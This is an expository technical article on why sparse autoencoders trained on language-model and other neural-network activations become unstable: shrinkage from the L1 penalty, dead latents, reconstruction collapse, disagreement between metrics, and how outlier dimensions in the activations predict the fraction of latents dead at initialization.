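# Instability and divergence in sparse autoencoder training for interpretability

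## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its training can fail

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each signal as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognize. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Training often fails, and people use "instability" to describe failures with different causes and signs.

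### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. Researchers usually collect activations from the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next, or from the outputs of the attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks that add to it.

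Studying these numbers one at a time reveals little about the network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as few features are present on any one token. If that is right, a long list of directions, with only a few in use at a time, describes the network better than its neurons do.

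Superposition remains a hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the motivation for sparse autoencoders as conditional on it. The text also notes that, even if the hypothesis holds, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data without further assumptions. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) takes the pragmatic view that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if superposition turned out to be false.

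### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers, and let the autoencoder have m latents, where m is usually much larger than n. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer. It has its own encoder weights wᵢ, its own encoder bias bᵢ and its own decoder direction dᵢ. In the standard design, which Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

$$z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i, \qquad f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$$

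and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i .$$

The encoder subtracts a shared bias b_d to center the input. It then measures how well the centered input matches each latent's encoder weights and adds that latent's own bias, giving the pre-activation zᵢ. A negative latent bias means the latent needs a stronger match to fire. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the latent's strength fᵢ is either zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each latent's decoder direction by fᵢ, sums the results and adds b_d back. Together, the decoder directions are called the dictionary.

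Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activation vectors of 512 numbers each. They kept the encoder weights separate from the decoder directions and found that latents with similar decoder directions learned encoder weights that tilt away from each other, which reduces confusion between the latents.

Training minimizes, on average over the data,

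$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much reconstruction the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one input, low, but a count changes in jumps and provides no usable gradient, so the penalty uses the sum of the latent activations instead. A value of λ does not carry over from one codebase to another because their losses are scaled differently. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the elements of the vector but sum the penalty over latents. In some runs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also divided the error by the average length of the activations.

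### What the L1 penalty does to activations

The substitute has a cost, which a case with two latents makes visible. Suppose that the decoder directions d₁ and d₂ have length one and stand at right angles, that the biases are zero, and that the input is x = 3d₁ + d₂. The loss is then

$$(3 - f_1)^2 + (1 - f_2)^2 + \lambda (f_1 + f_2),$$

and setting each derivative to zero gives f₁ = 3 − λ/2 and f₂ = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activations are 2.5 and 0.5, although 3 and 1 would reconstruct the input exactly. The exact answer costs 4 in penalty. The smaller activations cost 0.5 in error and 3 in penalty, 3.5 in all, so training prefers them. This is shrinkage. Both latents lose the same amount, which is a sixth of the strong activation but half of the weak one, and at λ = 2 the second latent falls silent on this input altogether.

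In the same example, multiplying both decoder directions by 10 and dividing both activations by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged and the same two latents active, but lowers the penalty for the exact answer from 4 to 0.4. A larger factor lowers it further. If nothing controls the length of the directions, an optimizer can therefore drive the penalty toward zero without making the code any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length one. The alternative is to penalize the product of activation and length, λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, in which the factor of 10 cancels.

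### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Three later designs separate the question of which latents fire from the question of how strongly.

TopK autoencoders keep the k largest latent activations on each input and set the rest to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI train them on reconstruction error with no L1 penalty. The choice of k sets L0 directly, and removing the penalty also removes the shrinkage it causes in the activations.

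Gated autoencoders run two encoder computations that share directions. One determines whether a latent fires, the other sets its strength, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. Because no gradient passes back through the on/off step, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a third loss term, which penalizes the error in reconstructing the input from the positive gate values through a frozen copy of the decoder.

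JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a learned threshold. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) penalizes the number of active latents directly, with a loss term of λ times L0. The loss on a single input is flat in the threshold except where it jumps, so the method estimates a gradient from inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The window's width is a separate hyperparameter, and the estimates are noisy if it is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

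### Why a dead latent cannot revive itself

A dead latent is one that has not fired on any input within a stated window of training steps or tokens. It tends to stay dead, and the reason follows from the loss. For one input, write r = x − x̂ for the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In the standard design with length-one directions, the gradients on latent i's own parameters, before any correction for the length constraint, are

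$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i)\; \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\; (x - b_d)$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = (\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i)\; \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, r$$

The symbol **1**[zᵢ > 0] equals one when the latent fires and zero when it does not. The bracket in the first two lines would make the latent fire more strongly when the missing part of the input points strongly enough along dᵢ. But the indicator multiplies that bracket, and fᵢ multiplies the third line, so all three gradients are exactly zero on any input where the latent does not fire. If it fires on no input in a batch, the average gradients are zero too. A dead latent's weights therefore stay where they were, apart from a brief drift caused by earlier gradients stored in the optimizer, even though the latent may point at precisely what the dictionary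 lacks.

The same argument mostly holds for the other designs, though the condition for firing changes. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent fires only if its pre-activation is positive and among the k largest, so a latent with a pre-activation well above zero can still die if k others are always larger. In a gated autoencoder, a latent receives gradient from any of the three loss terms only when its gate value is positive. JumpReLU is a partial exception, because a latent's threshold can still receive a gradient from pre-activations just below it, but not from those further below.

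Without intervention, a dead latent can revive only when parameters outside it change. Its pre-activation depends on the shared bias b_d, which training keeps updating through the latents that do fire. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that latents whose pre-activations had always been negative revived as this bias moved, and that latents that had always lost the TopK competition revived as their competitors' activations shrank. Revival through the bias can be extremely slow, so practitioners intervene by overwriting the dead latent's weights (neuron resampling) or by adding a loss term that gives it a gradient.

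### Four failures under one name

In optimization, a run strictly diverges when its loss or weights grow without limit. On a computer, such a run ends in an infinite value or in NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity). Once a NaN reaches the shared weights, every later update is useless. Of the four outcomes called instability, only this one is strict divergence. Bricken and colleagues write that resampling dead latents too often "causes training to diverge", but they give no numbers and don't say whether the loss grew without limit or only rose and stayed high.

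Reconstruction collapse is a large, lasting rise in error after a period in which the autoencoder reconstructed well. It can look like divergence on a loss curve, but the values stay finite. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, document it in a gated design whose latents can fire with either sign. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, a small open language model, using eight sparsity penalty strengths and three random seeds for each. They counted a run as collapsed if its final R² (one for perfect reconstruction, zero for always predicting the mean) fell below 0.5, or if its reconstruction loss exceeded ten times an early baseline on more than a tenth of the later steps. By this definition, 17 of the 24 runs collapsed, typically within a few steps of when training of the activation thresholds began.

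In the worst of these runs, R² ended at −4.26 and the squared error at 6.0. The squared error of a version half as wide, with different threshold settings, never exceeded 0.018 on the same activations. When Wieciech and colleagues patched the bad reconstruction into the language model, the model's loss rose from 3.15 to 8.18, still below the 11.76 they got by zeroing the activations. A check only for infinite or undefined values would have missed the failure.

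Two runs can also reach about the same loss with different dictionaries, even though neither run looks faulty when examined alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and found that 42% of latents had a close counterpart in the other run. Their dictionaries had about 32,000 latents and were trained on the small model Pythia-160M. They attribute the mismatch to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima. They also write that sparse autoencoders "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale", meaning that larger dictionaries differ more from each other, not that the loss grows without bound.

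As training data increases, reconstruction improves much sooner than the match between dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small token budgets with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference early, but in one TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched latents was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. This mismatch weakens a claim to have found the features that the model uses, though it need not matter to someone who only wants to reconstruct the activations accurately.

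In the remaining outcome, latents die while the loss keeps falling. The live latents continue to learn, so the loss curve looks healthy, even though the loss would have fallen further if the whole dictionary were in use. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead and reconstruction was substantially worse. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents.

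The usual scores are a poor guide to how many latents are alive, as two runs in the gated-autoencoder study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues show. Both are standard ReLU autoencoders with 196,608 latents, trained on the same residual-stream layer of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. In one, 98.7% of the latents (about 194,000) were alive, and in the other 8.55% (about 17,000). Loss recovered, the share of the language model's performance that survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, was 97.66% in the first and 97.64% in the second. The run with fewer live latents used more latents per input, 29.0 against 17.5, but its sparsity penalty was also weaker, so the dead latents may not be the reason.

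Dead latents make a dictionary less useful for interpretability because they reduce the number of concepts it can represent. If each live latent stands for one concept, a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts, as Simon and colleagues point out. They measured a death rate of that size on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. The remaining latents also have to represent what the dead ones don't, so each may mix several concepts, which is the problem the autoencoder was supposed to solve.

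Even 9,600 is an upper limit, because a latent can be alive and still contribute nothing new. In a replication published alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents in his dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had learned the same encoder direction.

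## What to measure during training

In most of machine learning, the loss on held-out data shows whether a method is working. Bricken and colleagues found no comparable number for sparse autoencoders that satisfied them. They considered the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together, but it did not generally track interpretability, and a run with hundreds of active latents per input could score better than a much sparser one. They settled on a combination of reconstruction error, firing rates, manual inspection of latents, and toy problems with known answers. A training log needs a similar combination, because a failure that is obvious in one measurement can be invisible in another.

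### Reconstruction error and R²

The squared reconstruction error should be logged separately from the sparsity penalty, since the total loss can fall while the error rises. The raw error is useful for following one run over time, but it is a poor way to compare layers or models because it depends on the scale of the activations. In experiments by Wieciech and colleagues, an error of 0.0375 at an MLP output of Pythia-1B came with an R² of 0.741, while an error almost twice as large, 0.072, at the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B came with a higher R² of 0.937.

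R² removes the scale. *Aligned Training* (2026) computes it as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2},$$

where μ is the mean activation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead divides the variance of the error, summed over dimensions, by the variance of the activations. The two formulas disagree when the error has a constant part. If every reconstruction is off by the same vector c, the variance of the error is zero and the second formula gives a perfect score, while the first subtracts ‖c‖² divided by the variance of the activations. A badly placed decoder bias causes this kind of error, so anyone who logs the second version should log the average error vector too.

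Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 − R². In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), it ranged from 0.1128 to 0.1131 across eight runs at one layer, measured on about a million activations drawn after training. When runs agree that closely, a drop of 0.01 in R² is worth investigating.

R² is an average, and a direction that matters on one token in 100,000 adds little to the variance. A dictionary can therefore lack many such directions while barely lowering R². Percentiles of the error over inputs help detect a different problem, a few terrible reconstructions among good ones.

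### Loss recovered, and a run where it disagrees with R²

Loss recovered measures the damage to the language model. Let H_orig be the model's loss with its original activations, H_zero its loss when zeros replace them, and H_rec its loss when the reconstructions do. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

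One of the collapsed runs that Wieciech and colleagues report (seed 0, sparsity coefficient 6.01 × 10⁻⁴) had an original loss of 3.153, a zeroed loss of 11.762 and a loss of 4.376 with the reconstruction. That gives

$$\frac{11.762 - 4.376}{11.762 - 3.153} = \frac{7.386}{8.609} \approx 0.86 .$$

The autoencoder's R² was −0.52, so predicting the mean activation for every token would have given a smaller squared error. The autoencoder still recovered 86% of the loss gap.

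Part of the explanation is that the two scores use different baselines. R² compares the autoencoder with the mean activation, while loss recovered compares it with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model deletes nearly everything the earlier layers computed, which here raises the loss by 8.6 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm). A bad reconstruction still scores well against a baseline this poor. Gao and colleagues make the same objection to loss recovered, on which their autoencoder with 16 million latents scores 98.2%. The added loss is harder to misread. In this run it was 1.22 nats, which multiplies the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) by 3.4.

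The scores also weight errors differently. Squared error weights every direction equally, whereas the language model's loss depends on what later layers use. Large errors on a few tokens can also make the scores differ. Suppose the error is 1% of the variance on 99 tokens out of 100 and 151 times the variance on the remaining one. The average error is then 1.52 times the variance and R² is −0.52, although the model receives nearly correct activations on 99% of tokens. Averages alone don't show whether the real run failed this way.

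Disagreement in the other direction also occurs, as these four runs from the same experiment show. The last column follows from the published losses.

| Seed | Sparsity coefficient | Squared error | R² | Loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0052 | 0.995 | 3.188 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 6.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.738 | −0.52 | 4.376 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3.89 × 10⁻³ | 0.212 | 0.814 | 6.964 | 0.56 |
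| 2 | 3.89 × 10⁻³ | 3.660 | −2.20 | 10.251 | 0.18 |

The third run has a respectable R² but degrades the language model's performance far more than the second run does, so neither score can substitute for the other.

Loss recovered is unreliable for a different reason at sites where zeroing the activations raises the loss only slightly. At the attention output of SmolLM3-3B, zeroing raises the loss by 0.037 nats, so an error of 0.01 nats in measuring the loss changes the score by 0.27. Wieciech and colleagues therefore do not compare loss recovered between sites, and rely on R² and squared error at the residual stream.

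### L0 and the gradient norm

R² means little without L0, because an autoencoder that uses more latents per input has an easier task. L0 alone is a poor indicator of collapse. In three neighboring runs of seed 0, L0 fell smoothly from 113 to 72 to 48 as the sparsity coefficient rose, while R² went from 0.795 to −0.52 to 0.937. L0 is even less informative in a TopK autoencoder, because k almost entirely determines it.

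The average can also hide an odd distribution. If half the inputs activate no latents and the other half activate 128, L0 is 64. L0 also doesn't measure how strongly latents activate, so it does not detect shrinkage. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* tracks shrinkage by dividing the summed absolute values of the reconstruction by those of the original, so a ratio of 1 would mean no shrinkage. In the earlier shrinkage example, the activations fall from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.75 if the two directions lie along coordinate axes.

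L0 may be wrong even when it is stable and R² is good. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features in both JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite, treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder, since small gains on it may not improve results on interpretability tasks.

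The gradient norm is the length of the vector containing the gradients of all parameters. A jump in the norm indicates a batch that could change the weights sharply, and an infinite or undefined value shows up in the norm before the optimizer applies the update. The norm is a poor detector of dead latents. If n live latents each contribute a gradient of length g, together they contribute g√n, so the norm only halves when three quarters of them die. The encoder gradient also grows with the length of the centered input, so one unusually large activation vector can cause a jump in a stable run. A low norm does not prove that training is going well, because a collapsed run that has settled at a high error can also have small gradients.

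Logging gradient norms separately for the encoder, decoder, biases and thresholds shows where a jump began. Many training scripts clip gradients, scaling them down when their norm exceeds a limit. The log should record the norm before clipping, since the norm after clipping never exceeds the limit.

### A rule for classifying a run

The test for collapse that Wieciech and colleagues applied belongs to a rule with three outcomes, based on R² and the reconstruction loss. The baseline is the median loss over an early settling window. That window ends when threshold warmup (the initial period with frozen thresholds) is over or when a tenth of the run has passed, whichever comes later. They then sort runs as follows:

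- *Collapsed*: final R² is below 0.5, or the loss exceeds 10 times the baseline on more than 10% of the steps after the window.
- *Degraded*: the run has not collapsed, but the loss exceeds 3 times the baseline on more than 25% of those steps.
- *Stable*: every other run.

The onset is the first sustained rise above 3 times the baseline after the window, reported relative to the step at which the thresholds begin to train.

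Take an invented run of 100,000 steps with 20,000 steps of warmup and a loss reading every 4,000 steps.

| Steps (thousands) | Loss readings |
|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.18, 0.19 |
| 24 to 40 | 0.19, 0.18, 0.70, 0.18, 0.17 |
| 44 to 60 | 0.80, 1.10, 2.40, 3.00, 2.60 |
| 64 to 80 | 1.50, 0.90, 0.70, 0.65, 0.50 |
| 84 to 100 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |

The window ends at step 20,000, and the median of the first five readings is 0.20, so the two limits are 0.60 and 2.00. Three of the 20 later readings, or 15%, exceed 2.00, so the run has collapsed. If the variance of the activations is 1.2, the run's final R² is 0.75, and a check at the end of training would have passed it. If "sustained" means at least two readings in a row, the lone 0.70 at step 32,000 does not count, and the onset is step 44,000, 24,000 steps after warmup ended. If the three highest readings had been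 1.90, the run would count as degraded instead of collapsed, because half of the later readings would still exceed 0.60.

The loss criterion matters in the real data too. Of the 17 collapsed runs, only three ended with loss recovered below 0.5. Twelve ended with R² below 0.5, and the other five were presumably classed as collapsed because of their loss history.

The rule misses some instability. A run that spends 9% of its later steps at 100 times the baseline and then recovers counts as stable. A run that is already unstable during the settling window gets an inflated baseline, which makes later instability harder to detect. The rule also cannot identify an onset before the window ends. The percentages are conventions that suit this experiment, so a log should include the whole loss curve as well as the label.

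### How long a latent must be silent to count as dead

The fraction of dead latents can only be interpreted alongside the window of data used to count them, which varies between papers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts a latent as dead if the autoencoder selected it for none of the last 10 million activations, and finds at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses a window of one million tokens and finds none out of 4,096. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, counts the latents that never fire on its evaluation set.

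If a latent fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it never fires in a window of W tokens is (1 − p)^W, or about e^(−pW). A working latent that doesn't fire in the window is counted as dead, and the table gives the chance of this.

| How often the latent fires | Window of 1 million tokens | Window of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
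| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% |

Suppose half of the latents in a dictionary each fire on an average of one token in 10 million, and the rest fire often. Measuring over a window of 1 million tokens gives a dead fraction of about 45%, while a window of 10 million tokens gives about 18%. Short windows are even less reliable for real latents, because a latent for a rare topic may fire many times in one document and then not at all for thousands of documents.

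A long window delays the detection of dead latents. Under the 10-million rule, a latent that died 9 million activations ago still counts as alive, and no latent can count as dead until the first 10 million activations have passed. That takes about 78,000 steps at the batch size of 128 that Wieciech and colleagues used on SmolLM3-3B, or 17% of their full run. It takes about 1,200 steps at the batch size of 8,192 that Bricken and colleagues used. Comparing two dead fractions therefore requires converting any window stated in steps to tokens.

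Even when measured correctly, the dead fraction is a poor predictor of reconstruction quality. On the Pythia-1B MLP output with 64 active latents per input, a gated autoencoder with 74% of its latents dead reached an R² of 0.711, while AbsTopK, which keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, reached 0.666 with almost no dead latents. At the site of the collapse in SmolLM3-3B, the sign-aware runs had about 40% dead latents and an average R² close to zero, while the ordinary gated runs had about 57% dead and an R² of at least 0.99. Having few dead latents also does not guarantee that the autoencoder has learned the right features. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which uses synthetic data with 16,384 known features, one baseline had only two dead latents but recovered the features less accurately than the proposed method.

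### The histogram of firing rates

The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. A histogram of all densities, on a logarithmic scale, contains much more information than a count of dead latents. The useful information is in the histogram's shape, since the mean density is always L0 divided by the number of latents (32/4,096, or about 0.8%, in the text-to-speech autoencoder). Measuring the left edge of the histogram requires more than 10 million tokens, because a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires only once on average in a sample of that size.

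Latents that fire on almost everything can be hard to explain. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes one that fires on 99.3% of samples. Its written explanation predicts when it fires with an F1 score of 0.40, where 1 is perfect. A latent for a raised half of the diaphragm fires on 0.03% of samples, and its explanation scores 0.97. Across the dictionary, however, density (how often a latent fires) did not correlate with interpretability, so an extreme density is a reason to inspect a latent but not enough to discard it.

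The histogram of firing frequencies can reveal a problem even when the standard scores improve. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of preliminary research notes, reports a test of a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations. The penalty improved loss recovered at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but made the latents much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to an increase in frequently firing latents, the most frequent of which fired on more than 10% of tokens.

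### Latents that almost never fire

Bricken and colleagues found two peaks in many of their density histograms, although they had expected latents to be either meaningful or completely dead. In one dictionary, the peaks lay near densities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. Almost all latents in the higher-density group were interpretable, and almost none in the lower-density group were. The team named the lower-density group the ultralow density cluster.

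A count of dead latents can miss this cluster entirely, because its latents still fire occasionally. Longer training killed more of them, so a dead fraction that rises late in a run does not necessarily mean that useful latents are being lost. Bricken and colleagues preferred to count the latents in the right-hand cluster. In wide dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, the two clusters overlap, and separating them also requires each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

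The rarely firing latents in Neel Nanda's replication formed a cluster with nearly parallel encoder vectors. On one input, 95% of them fired together, but their decoder vectors looked random. A second random seed produced the same encoder direction, which suggested that the direction came from the language model rather than from chance in training.

Anthropic's explanation begins with neurons in the language model that are weakly active on all data. The rarely firing latents have almost all their encoder weight on these neurons. Ordinary latents have similar weight on them, but also large weights on other neurons.

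The gradient of the standard loss shows how this could happen. Suppose a latent's decoder direction is not yet useful, so on average it doesn't align with the reconstruction error. When the latent fires, the gradient on its encoder weights comes only from the L1 term and is λ(x − b_d). Gradient descent then lowers the weights on the neurons that made the latent fire, and over time these weights shrink toward zero.

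After the autoencoder subtracts the shared bias b_d, a weakly active neuron has nearly the same nonzero value v on every token. Each time a latent fires, its weight on that neuron changes by −ηλv, where η is the learning rate, so the neuron's contribution to the latent's pre-activation changes by −ηλv². This change is negative whatever the sign of v and applies to almost every token, so it acts like a drop in the latent's own bias. Since v depends on the language model and the shared bias, all failing latents move in the same direction. They rarely fire, so their decoder vectors receive little training and can stay close to their random starting values.

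On this account, the cluster consists of latents that the L1 penalty is killing before they learn to represent anything useful. This fits the agreement between seeds and the failure of an attempted fix. When Nanda trained an autoencoder with the shared direction ruled out, a new cluster formed along another direction, as expected if the penalty causes the cluster and the direction is only the easiest way to stop a latent from firing. Anthropic reports confirming some implications on larger models but presents the idea as a potential explanation. Because this explanation depends on the L1 penalty, it does not cover rarely firing latents in a TopK autoencoder trained without one.

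## Checking the activations before training

Some latents are dead before the sparsity penalty can affect them. Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on activations from language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, a small language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. Layers within one model can differ just as much, so the type of data does not explain the gap. In ESM3, a protein language model, more than 80% of latents were dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones. Most of the difference comes from a property of the activations that can be measured in one pass over a sample.

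### A constant shift and a varying signal

In layers where many latents die, a few dimensions of the activation vector hold large values that barely change from token to token. Simon and colleagues call these dimension-level outliers. They shift every input, unlike a single token with an extreme norm.

Let μ be the average activation vector. Before training, all biases are zero, so the pre-activation of latent i is

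$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

A latent's pre-activation is the sum of a shift, which is the same on every input, and a signal, which varies with the input. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions, one of which always equals 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each latent's encoder weights start as a random direction of length one, so the signal also has a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose weight on the outlier dimension is 0.01 has a shift of 10 and fires on every input. If the weight is −0.01, the shift is −10 and no ordinary input can make the latent fire. A typical weight is about 0.03 in size, so most shifts are larger than 10 in size. Whether a latent fires depends on the input only if its weight on the outlier dimension is very close to zero.

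Outlier severity compares the shift with the signal:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. In the example, γ is 1,000/√999, or about 32. Only the lengths of the two vectors matter, so ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each are as harmful as one with a mean of 1,000.

### From γ to a death rate

The initial death rate follows from γ. With random encoder directions in d dimensions, the shifts of different latents are approximately normally distributed with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. Across inputs, the signal of one latent typically has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d. The ratio of the first standard deviation to the second is γ for any model size, because d cancels.

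A latent is dead by ReLU if none of N sampled inputs brings its pre-activation above zero. If signals are normally distributed, the largest of N values is about C standard deviations, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 100,000 samples, C ≈ 4.26. A latent with a shift below −C‖σ‖/√d stays silent on the whole sample, and the share of latents with such a shift is

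$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In a TopK autoencoder with n latents, a latent must also rank among the k largest on at least one input. When γ is high, the signals are too small to reorder the shifts, so the ranking hardly changes from input to input. The level a latent has to reach is then roughly the shift that only k latents exceed, which lies t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero. This gives

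$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For k = 64 and 8,192 latents, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 15, C/γ is 0.284, so the formulas give Φ(−0.284) ≈ 39% and Φ(2.13) ≈ 98%.

| γ | Pre-activation never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The columns should not be added, because the right-hand column is already the total. The TopK formula counts every latent that never reaches the top k, including those whose pre-activations are never positive. Counts on real activations assign each dead latent to one cause, so they can be added. On Evo1, a genomic model, Simon and colleagues found that 17% of latents were dead by ReLU and 79% by TopK, or 96% in all.

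Half of all random directions point away from the mean, so at the extreme γ in the last row, half of the latents never have a positive pre-activation. The same 64 of the remaining latents fill the top k on every input.

The sample size has little effect on the prediction, since C rises only from 3.72 to 4.75 between 10,000 and 1 million samples. Dictionary width has a larger effect. With k = 64 and γ = 5, the TopK formula gives about 480 live latents out of 8,192 at the start of training and about 1,500 out of a million, which is only three times as many for a dictionary 122 times as wide.

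### How well the formulas hold

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on synthetic activations, where they controlled γ through a single outlier dimension. Death rates rose steadily with γ. The ReLU formula's predictions matched the observed rates closely, and the TopK formula's predictions became accurate above a γ of about 3. Changing the spread of the data at a fixed mean gave the same curves as changing the mean, which supports the view that death rates depend on the ratio of the two.

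They then measured γ and initial death rates for 454 combinations of model and layer. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The formula also predicted some of the percentages correctly, which a rank correlation does not test. For example, AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, as predicted.

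The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths when signals have heavy tails. For a normally distributed signal, the largest of 100,000 values is about 4.3 standard deviations. At layer 29 of ESM3, the median maximum over 5,000 random directions was 8.0 standard deviations. The formula counts a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations as dead, but at this layer an occasional extreme input makes it fire. Some layers of ESM3 and its smaller relative ESM2-650M therefore had 5–15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than predicted. The formula is a close approximation when excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution, is below about 0.3 on the average activation dimension. Above that, the result is better treated as an upper bound.

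Measuring γ correctly also requires putting every token's activations on a common scale. When biases are zero, multiplying a token's activation vector by a positive number does not change the ranking of its pre-activations. But if some tokens have much longer vectors than others, σ grows faster than μ, and γ comes out too low. Simon and colleagues therefore applied LayerNorm to the activations used for measuring γ, while still training the autoencoders on the originals. The correction makes little difference for ESM3, raising γ by a median factor of 1.1, but in the vision model DINOv3-7B the median factor is 5.3 and the largest is 16.9. Without it, the DINOv3-7B layers with higher γ appear to have fewer dead latents, when they actually have more.

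### Why training repairs the offset slowly

The shared bias b_d can learn the mean and remove the shift, but it learns slowly when γ is large. In Simon and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. At a γ of about 20, it had reached about 90% after 2 million steps. At 30 or more, it had reached only 50–70%, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

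At γ = 20, latents that had positive pre-activations but never reached the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, whether the bias was trainable or frozen. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations revived only with a trainable bias. They did so slowly, and some were still dead at the end.

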